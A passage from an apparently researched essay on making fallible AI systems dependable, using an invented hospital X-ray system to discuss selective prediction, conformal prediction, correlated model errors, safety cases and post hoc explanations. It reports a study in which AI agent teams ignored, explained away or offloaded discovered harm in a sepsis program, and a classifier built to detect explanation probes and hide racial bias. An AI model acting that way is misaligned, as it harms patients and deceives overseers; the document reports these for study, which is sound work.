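Another possibility is that reinforcement learning sped up each company's progress only once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, points out that the growth rate of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic's recent acceleration is the same change OpenAI went through earlier. Scores would keep rising at the new rate, but we shouldn't expect the rate itself to keep doubling.

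### Marcus's position and the evidence on reliability

Marcus has put more weight on reliability as capability has risen. In February 2025 he said the industry was making "mild improvements" without solving unreliability, hallucination and occasionally absurd reasoning. He accepted that extra computing at answer time would help for a while on some kinds of problem. But he noted that companies demonstrated it mostly on mathematics and code, where they can generate large amounts of verified data, and he doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended real world. He concluded that scaling might be part of the solution, but that trustworthy AI would probably need "genuinely new ideas". After GPT-5 came out that August, he blamed its remaining errors on poor performance outside the training data, the weakness he had described in 2022.

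Marcus's phrase "mild improvements" is no longer defensible. His observation about mathematics has held up better, since the most impressive results of 2026 came in a field where people or programs can check an answer. A mathematician can discard 999 failed proofs and publish the one that works. The previous section called this pass@k, success on at least one of many attempts, whereas a hospital needs something much closer to pass^k, success on every attempt. Proof checkers are also symbolic programs of the kind Marcus wanted to combine with neural networks, so he can claim some support from those results, even though neural networks found the proofs.

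The third claim, that reliability has stopped rising, overstates the evidence. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' reliability had improved modestly while their accuracy rose a lot, and METR's 80% time horizons have lengthened along with its 50% ones. Neither kind of test measures failure rates nearly as low as high-stakes uses require. No published scaling law covers rare, harmful errors, and a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath doesn't show how the rate of such errors changes with scale.

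Extra computing at answer time can remove random errors, but not errors the model makes every time. Suppose the two refund agents from the previous section, each right 90% of the time, work out each answer five times and act on the majority. The agent that fails at random is now right 99.1% of the time. The agent that always fails on two-currency requests is still right 90% of the time, because all five attempts at those requests make the same mistake. Voting could even hide the problem, since five matching answers look like good evidence that the answer is right.

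### What a larger model could do for the hospital

The invented X-ray system misses 5 in 100 urgent findings, and the hospital will accept 1 in 100. Suppose that its miss rate followed a power law in training compute, as loss does, with exponent α. To cut the rate by a factor of r, the supplier would need r^(1/α) times more computing power:

| Exponent α | To reach 1 in 100 | To reach 1 in 1,000 |
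|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 times | 2,500 times |
| 0.3 | about 210 times | about 460,000 times |
| 0.1 | about 10 million times | about 10¹⁷ times |

Whether a larger model is a realistic solution depends almost entirely on the exponent, and the exponent for missed findings can't be inferred from the one for predicting text. The hospital could ask the supplier to run two or three sizes of the model on the same urgent cases, but it would need a lot of them. On 299 cases, the present system would miss about 15, give or take 4. With an exponent of 0.3, a model trained with four times the computing power would miss about 10, give or take 3, so random variation could easily hide the improvement. The hospital could compare two models more precisely by looking only at the cases on which they disagree.

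A power law of this form also assumes that the miss rate can fall to zero. It can't if some findings don't show up on the X-ray, or if radiologists have labelled some of the images wrongly. If 2 in every 100 urgent findings didn't show up, no model, however large, would reach the hospital's limit.

Whether a larger network would remove the misses also depends on their causes. Half of the hospital's 100 annual misses are pneumonia in outpatients. If those cases are simply faint, a larger network trained on more examples might well find them. The 35 misses on the new portable scanner probably depend more on whether the training data includes images from such scanners. The 15 missed collapsed lungs are the most dangerous, and a larger network is least likely to fix them, because the current one has learned to look for the chest tube. Training a larger network on the same images would still favor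 relying on the tube, and the network might become even better at spotting it.

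## Building safeguards around a fallible model

If neither retraining nor a larger model brings misses within the hospital's limit, the hospital can still choose which images the model handles alone, add a second opinion, or write rules that override the model's output. These safeguards can make the whole system more dependable than the model itself, as long as their assumptions hold.

### Passing the uncertain cases to a person

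Selective prediction lets a system answer only when it is confident enough and pass the other cases to someone else. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes it with a function h, which gives the answer, and a function g, which gives a confidence score, often the highest probability the network assigns to any label. The system outputs h(x) if g(x) is at or above a threshold τ, and otherwise abstains.

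Suppose the invented hospital sets the threshold so that a radiologist reads the fifth of images on which the system is least certain. Those 20,000 images hold 500 of the year's 2,000 urgent findings, including 85 of the 100 that the system would have missed. If the radiologist misses 2% of the 500, or 10 patients, and the system misses another 15 among the images the radiologist doesn't read, total misses fall from 100 to 25. That is 1.25% of urgent findings, still above the 1% limit.

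Sending every image to the radiologist wouldn't help, because a radiologist who read all 2,000 urgent cases at the same 2% miss rate would miss 40. The radiologist and the system do better together than either does alone because they make different mistakes. Sending another image to the radiologist is worthwhile only if the system was likely enough to get it wrong.

With a perfect confidence score, the radiologist would need to read only the 100 images that the system gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap between real scores and this ideal to five sources: ambiguous inputs, a model too limited for the task, poor ranking of cases, small samples, and practical problems such as distribution shift. Better calibration usually does little to improve the ranking. If a correction lowers every confidence score but keeps the order, the same images stay at the bottom of the list. Rabanser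 and Papernot found that scores drawing on more features of the input improved the order more.

A threshold can come with a statistical guarantee. According to *ShiftGuard* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv devised a method that uses labelled cases to pick a threshold with a proven bound on the error rate among the answers given. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025), Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker tried a similar procedure on skin and tissue images. Beyond a certain point, rejecting more images lowered the accuracy they could guarantee, because too few labelled cases remained above the threshold. The hospital would also have to apply the guarantee to urgent cases alone, because its system is already right on 99.98% of the images it keeps, even counting the 15 misses.

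Those 15 might well be the collapsed lungs, because a network that relies on chest tubes to detect them may give a confident negative when there is no tube. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar problem with satellite images. As test conditions moved further from the training data, the benefit of dropping the least confident 10% of answers shrank to nothing, and for the most overconfident models it turned negative.

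Researchers have tested a closely related arrangement on real chest X-rays, in which AI clears the normal images and radiologists read the rest. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* and found that the systems caught 97.8% of abnormal images, but results varied widely. At visa screening centres in the United Arab Emirates, a system missed 749 of 19,632 abnormal images, or 3.8%. In an Indian study, AI sorted 99.8% of a million images on its own and missed a third of the abnormal ones.

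Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical use. Their best evidence is their own study, which lists 290 misses among 260,348 abnormal images and no false alarms. But they count 45% of a general screening population as abnormal, while the introduction to their review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. They may have counted as abnormal every image that the AI didn't clear, in which case the lack of false alarms means little.

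### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of one, and guarantees how often the set contains the right label. A common version works like this:

1. Take n labelled cases that the network has not trained on. Score each by how badly the network did, for example one minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and use the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as a cutoff. With 999 cases and α = 10%, that is the 900th.
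3. For a new image, include every label whose score would be at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee, called coverage, is

P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning the new case and the labelled ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds for any network, though a poor one produces larger prediction sets.

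The guarantee is an average over all cases, so like an accuracy figure, it can hide failures on the 2% of images that are urgent. A method that included the right label for every non-urgent image but only half of the urgent ones would still have 99% coverage. In tests on seven skin conditions, Mehrtens and colleagues found that overall coverage was on target, but the sets contained the right label more often than the target for ordinary moles and less often for melanoma.

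The hospital could calibrate on urgent cases alone. Suppose it takes n of them and sets the cutoff at the least suspicious one, so that any image at least as suspicious keeps "urgent" in its set. The chance that this rule will drop "urgent" from more than 1 in 100 future urgent cases is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 299, the same number of cases as in the zero-failure test. The drawback is that one very faint case can lower the cutoff so far that a large share of normal images also keep the label "urgent".

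When there are only two possible labels, a prediction set containing both tells the doctor nothing. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a method could reach 90% coverage by giving both labels for 90% of images and the wrong label for the other 10%. The coverage guarantee also does not apply to the single-label answers by themselves, so Mehrtens and colleagues recommend selective prediction for choosing which answers to trust.

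Exchangeability fails when the hospital changes scanners or starts treating different patients. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tissue slides from three clinics and tested them on slides from two others, where coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage. A change in how common a disease is can also break the guarantee, even if the images look the same.

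### Several models voting

A majority vote among three models corrects any error that only one of them makes. If each model is wrong on 5% of cases and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

3 · 0.05² · 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

of cases, which would satisfy the hospital. Now suppose that all three models share a fifth of their errors. On 1% of cases they are all wrong together, and voting can't help. Their other errors coincide often enough to make the majority wrong on roughly another 0.5%, for a total of about 1.5%. Shared errors alone use up the hospital's whole allowance. Three networks trained on the same X-rays could easily share some, since all three might learn to look for the chest tube.

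Language models share a lot of errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

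Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted this overlap into a number of independent votes. If k models' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For nine models from seven families, φ was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. However many similar models joined it, the total would never exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, and independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

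In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. A few of the 17 may have faulty answer keys, which would look the same as an error that every model shares.

Voting among models can be less accurate than using one good model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote of 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provides no way to identify which.

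Buying models from different companies is the obvious remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may disappoint. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one study, 15 models judged true and false claims, and simple classifiers read each verdict from the model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Roughly half of the overlap came from the models' error rates, so a more different partner could bring no benefit if it was also less accurate.

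Diversity should matter more for accurate models. If two models each have an error rate of 5% and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the formula gives a 1.5% chance that both are wrong on the same case, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "A is heavier than B" and "A is lighter than B". If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. The check can't detect the error when both models have the order backwards, because their answers are consistent.

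Voting works better against programming errors. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in which students wrote 27 versions of one program, this time using AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance, and many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, a majority vote of three programs failed 131 times on average, compared with 387 times for a single program. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the three-program vote would have failed less than once on average.

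### Adding agents can reduce checking

Developers also divide work among several agents, often with one reviewing another. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

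In the main test, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a manager split the work among eight programmers.

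With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. The gap didn't grow with capability on every task. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

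Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a pattern psychologists have studied in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and so less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they discovered harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. The gap averaged 24 points across the five models, but shrank to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained the gap less well in the recommender task.

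Asking agents to review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models in the sepsis task. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work, and made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished product, with authority to change any file. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since it didn't increase testing. All five models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

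A second checker helps the hospital only if somebody still has to check the whole result. If two reviewers each assume that the other has looked, they may catch fewer errors than one reviewer working alone.

### Simple controllers that take over

A fallback controller is a simple program that takes control when a complex one is about to do something dangerous. A car, for example, could let a neural network drive as long as there is room to stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of

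v·t + v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 43 metres to stop, assuming half a second to react and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. If the gap to the nearest obstacle falls to that distance, the fallback system applies the brakes. The car then stops in time whatever the network outputs, as long as the fallback system's measurements are right, the brakes work and the obstacle isn't approaching.

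A fallback also makes testing easier. Suppose the driving network creates a dangerous situation on 1 trip in 1,000 and the fallback fails in 1 dangerous situation in 1,000. If the two failures are unrelated, the car crashes once in a million trips. Testers need about 3,000 failure-free trials to support each 1-in-1,000 claim, but three million to support the one-in-a-million claim directly. However, they also have to show that the failures are unrelated, which is the problem Butler and Finelli found with multiple versions of aircraft software. If the car uses a neural network to detect obstacles, both the driving network and the fallback will miss any pedestrian it overlooks. Braking may also be the wrong response, such as in the fast lane of a motorway.

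The hospital can also add a simple rule that does not depend on the X-ray network's confidence. Suppose a radiologist also reads the X-ray of every patient who arrives with sudden breathlessness or chest pain. If this adds 200 urgent cases, including all 15 that the system would still have missed, and the radiologist misses 4 of the 200, total misses fall to 14, or 0.7%, which is within the hospital's limit.

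### Proving what a network will do

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input in some range. It works well on small rule-based controllers, but neural networks are difficult to verify because of their size. Each max(0, z) unit is off when its sum z is negative and on otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

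Some algorithms rule out most patterns without examining them. In 2017 researchers used one to prove properties of experimental drone collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. By comparison, a standard network for images of 224 by 224 pixels has about 800,000 units in its first layer alone.

A faster method tracks the range of values each unit can take. If every pixel can change by at most ε, the sum entering a first-layer unit can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The verifier uses the ranges from each layer to compute those for the next. Any proof it finds is valid, but the ranges widen with each layer, so it often fails to prove something that is true.

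Verification also needs a precise statement of what to prove. Engineers can write one for "never turn towards the other aircraft", but nobody has a formula for what a collapsed lung looks like. For an X-ray network, they can mostly prove only that tiny changes to an image won't change its answer. A network that relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs could pass that test by giving the same wrong answer for every slightly altered version of an image.

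### Human review and over-reliance

The hospital's calculations so far assume that the radiologist misses 2% of urgent findings regardless of what the system shows. Over-reliance, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly, could raise that rate. With the breathlessness rule in place, the radiologist sees 700 urgent cases, including all 100 that the system gets wrong. If the screen shows the system's verdict and the radiologist wrongly accepts it in a fifth of those 100 cases, that adds 20 misses. The radiologist also misses 2% of the other 680, which brings the total to about 34, or 1.7%, and puts the hospital over its limit again.

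One way to reduce the risk is to have the radiologist decide first. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) compared 260,739 women in Germany screened with a system that does this and 201,079 screened without it. If a radiologist judged an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted a second look. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, with no increase in the share of women recalled for more tests.

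The same software tagged other images as normal before radiologists read them, which could lead radiologists to rely on it too much. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged images and 67 seconds on the rest. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 women with tagged images, or 0.13 per 1,000. In the comparison group, where radiologists couldn't see the tags, the rate among women whose images the software would have tagged was 0.23 per 1,000.

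That difference is weak evidence of over-reliance. It rests on 45 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups weren't alike. Radiologists who saw the tags also recalled a slightly larger share of these women, which careless reading wouldn't produce. Eisemann and colleagues include employees of the manufacturer, and a randomised trial would be more convincing.

Sweden has run a trial of AI-supported mammography screening with 105,934 women. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's images from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) gives the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard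 double reading. That is about 82 women compared with 93, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The trial supports the claim that AI with fewer human readings was no worse than double reading, which is more modest than AusDoc's headline claim of a 12% cut.

### Monitoring and safety cases

The hospital has to keep checking these numbers after release, but random checks are a poor way to do it. Before the breathlessness rule, the system handled 80,000 images a year alone and missed 15 urgent findings. If radiologists reread a random 5% of those images, they would find an average of 0.75 misses a year, with a 47% chance of finding none. The hospital could check more efficiently by following up patients who return within days and by tracking results separately for each scanner.

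Conformal prediction can also serve as an alarm. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict kidney disease, coverage was 97% on familiar data and about 22% on another patient population, against a target of 90%. A drop that large is hard to overlook, but staff can measure it only once they know the correct diagnoses.

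A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. The hospital's might start like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reads the least certain fifth of images and those of all breathless patients or patients with chest pain | Records of who read each image | A backlog that leads staff to skip images |
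| Those images include all the urgent findings that the system would miss | Tests on labelled urgent cases from every scanner | A new model version, scanner or patient group |
| The radiologist misses no more than 2% of urgent findings | Second readings of a sample | Showing the system's verdict first |

The argument ends with 14 expected misses against a limit of 20, so six more would use up the margin. Writing the argument down gives the hospital a list of changes that should trigger new tests. The hospital should also record who is responsible for acting on those changes. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on British practice, lists the lack of clear accountability for errors among the obstacles to letting AI report without a radiologist.

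Aviation has long experience with arguments of this kind, but its rules for machine learning are unfinished. Conventional certification traces software from written requirements down to lines of code, and nobody can trace a network's weights that way. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked on an alternative since 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish the main standard, ED-324, in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on December 31.

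The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) was still presenting them as a proposal at a conference of aviation authorities in September. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the specifications cover systems that learned from fixed data and that assist people or work alongside them. The agency intends to extend the framework to reinforcement learning and generative AI later.

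## Choosing between an interpretable model and explanations of a black box

The safeguards in the previous section can work even if nobody knows why the model gives a particular answer. But they would be easier to design if the hypothetical hospital knew that its system finds collapsed lungs by looking for chest tubes. To learn such things, the hospital can either keep the black box and add post hoc explanations of its outputs, or replace the black box with an interpretable model, whose steps staff can follow directly.

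### LIME and saliency maps

A post hoc explanation of a single output usually gives each feature of the input a score for how much it contributed. A feature might be the patient's age, a word in a report or a patch of an X-ray. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. For an X-ray, it goes like this:

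1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies with randomly chosen patches greyed out, and record the network's output for each copy.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from the patches present, using only a few patches.

The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. If f is the black box, g the linear model and π(z) the closeness of copy z to the original, LIME looks for the g that minimises

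Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

LIME relies on a curve's tendency to look almost straight up close. If the network's output curves sharply even near this X-ray, no linear model will describe it faithfully. Patches also can't express a property of the whole picture, such as its colour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The hospital shortcut that Zech and colleagues found is partly of this kind, since it wasn't confined to one part of the X-ray. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's explanations are also uncertain because it picks its copies at random. Two runs on one X-ray may highlight different patches.

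Saliency maps use derivatives instead of altered copies of the input. The simplest kind computes how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, then colours each pixel by that amount. An attacker uses the same kind of derivatives to build an adversarial input.

A popular variant, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last image-processing layer. That layer consists of many grids of activity, each responding to one kind of pattern. For grid Aᵏ with Z cells, Grad-CAM averages the derivatives of the score y to get a weight, then adds up the weighted grids and removes negative values:

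wₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σ wₖ · Aᵏ)

Stretched over the X-ray, the result is a blurry heatmap of the regions that raised the score.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its features, and called the method SHAP. The share of feature i is

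φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature i. The term f(S) is the model's prediction from the features in S alone. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula therefore adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature i makes.

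Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk of pneumonia from two features, a hospital's marker in the corner of the X-ray and a cloudy area, or opacity, in the lung. The numbers are invented:

| Features present | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| Marker alone | 0.3 |
| Opacity alone | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.7 |

If the marker is added first, it raises the predicted risk by 0.2 and the opacity then adds 0.4. If the opacity is added first, it adds 0.1 and the marker then adds 0.5. The marker's average contribution is 0.35 and the opacity's is 0.25, which together account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.7. The marker gets the larger share even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs, so the explanation shows that the model relies on a shortcut.

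Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values meet three conditions. The features' shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's usual settings can break the first and third conditions. But the proof covers only methods that give each feature one number, which can lose information. In the example, the marker alone adds 0.2, the opacity alone adds 0.1, and having both adds another 0.3 that comes only from the combination. Shapley values split that 0.3 equally between the two features.

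Exact Shapley values are also impractical to compute for most models. The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature and reaches about a million at 20, so software has to sample them. A trained network also can't normally accept a missing feature. The usual approximation replaces the missing feature with values from other patients and treats the features as independent, which can produce impossible patients, such as a 90-year-old with a child's bones.

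### What explanations have exposed

Ribeiro and colleagues showed that LIME can reveal faults that a test score can miss. They trained a program to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always ones about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, its accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained on cleaned data was less accurate on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by the original test score would have meant picking the worse program. Most people recruited online, who were not machine learning experts, picked the better one after seeing explanations from both.

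In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. After they saw the explanations, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

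The conditions suited the method because the students knew about misleading correlations, their only task was to judge the classifier, and snow is easy to recognise in a highlighted patch. Developers who audit a model before release work in similar conditions, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they used saliency maps to find the left-right markers.

### Tests of faithfulness

Nobody knows what a correct saliency map looks like, so nobody can check a map against one. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) introduced two tests that can still detect some bad maps. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, either all at once or layer by layer, and compares the maps before and after. Random weights contain nothing the network has learned, so a map that hardly changes can't reflect what it learned. The second trains a new network on the same data with shuffled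 labels and compares its maps with those of the original.

Some popular methods produced much the same maps either way, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) report in *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that plain derivative maps and ordinary Grad-CAM passed. They take this as evidence that some methods are more faithful than others, so a general dismissal of post hoc explanation goes too far.

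*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the test's results depend on the images used. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight the object. In redesigned tests with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Failing the original test is weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. Nor is a pass strong evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the weights and still mislead.

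A dishonest developer can also exploit how some explanation methods work. LIME and SHAP test a model on artificial inputs, many of which look unlike real data. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that could detect such inputs. It classified real criminal defendants by race but applied a harmless rule to the artificial cases. The explanations, especially LIME's, pointed mainly to the harmless feature. A hospital that asks a supplier for SHAP values as proof that a model behaves well is therefore relying partly on the supplier's honesty.

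### What an attribution can't tell a user

Even honest and correctly calculated Shapley values may not answer the question a hospital has in mind. Consider three invented networks that all give the patient from the example a risk of 0.7:

| | Neither | Marker alone | Opacity alone | Both | Marker's Shapley value | Fall in risk if the marker is erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
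| Network B | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Network C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0 |

The marker gets 0.35 and the opacity 0.25 in every case. But erasing the marker would cut the first network's prediction from 0.7 to 0.2 and leave the third network's unchanged.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a much more general result. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls when a certain feature of this patient increases a little. The user looks at the attribution and decides by any rule. Call the chance of correctly recognising a rising output the specificity, and the chance of correctly recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each taken for the model on which the rule does worst. Then

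specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip reaches 0.5 on both, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem covers every method that assigns features shares adding up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and that scores a feature independently of the others when the model treats it independently. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline, often a black image, to the real input.

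The proof works because these methods compare the patient with a baseline that may be very different. Someone can change a model's behaviour far from this patient without changing it nearby, and so give the feature any attribution they like. Neural networks are flexible enough to represent both the original and the altered model. Simple derivatives don't have this problem, at least for very small changes, because they depend only on the model's behaviour close to the patient.

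A worst-case guarantee might matter little in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions predicted how the output responded to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and derivative methods did better on some simple tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image result is weaker evidence about heatmaps that highlight whole regions, because the study treated every pixel as a separate feature. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that a single group of correlated features can make attribution fail even when the function is very simple, and that scoring groups of features can avoid this problem.

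Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model many times to answer it. For example, a tester can check whether an X-ray network depends on a marker by erasing the marker and seeing if the score changes. This takes more runs, but it measures the behaviour the tester cares about.

Another response is to compare several explanation methods. Schuster and Boge argue that the methods should agree in comparable situations, but that agreement isn't enough, because they might all be wrong in the same way. They also require each method to give consistent explanations across related cases before they count its results. That seems right, for the same reason that three networks trained on the same X-rays don't provide three independent opinions.

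### Clinicians shown a biased model

Explanations could still be useful if they helped doctors notice bad predictions. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as likely to have pneumonia.

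About half the participants saw only the predictions. The others also saw heatmaps of the X-ray regions that the model relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and their accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is therefore possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

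The age-biased model's heatmaps showed the problem by highlighting bones, where low density is a sign of old age, and leaving the lungs mostly unmarked. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both the heatmap and what it implies about the model. In the wolf experiment, students trained in machine learning were judging whether a classifier was sound, whereas these clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

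Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, had predicted this kind of trouble. They say post hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding", because users feel they know how the black box works when they have seen only an approximation of its outputs. A plausible explanation can make people overconfident, particularly if it fits what they already believe. Tiny changes to an image may also produce quite different explanations. After an accident, an approximation of the model may mislead investigators, and a system built from several black boxes would need several of them.

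They criticize regulators who would make explanations a condition of approving medical devices. They accept that researchers can use post hoc methods to generate ideas to test, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

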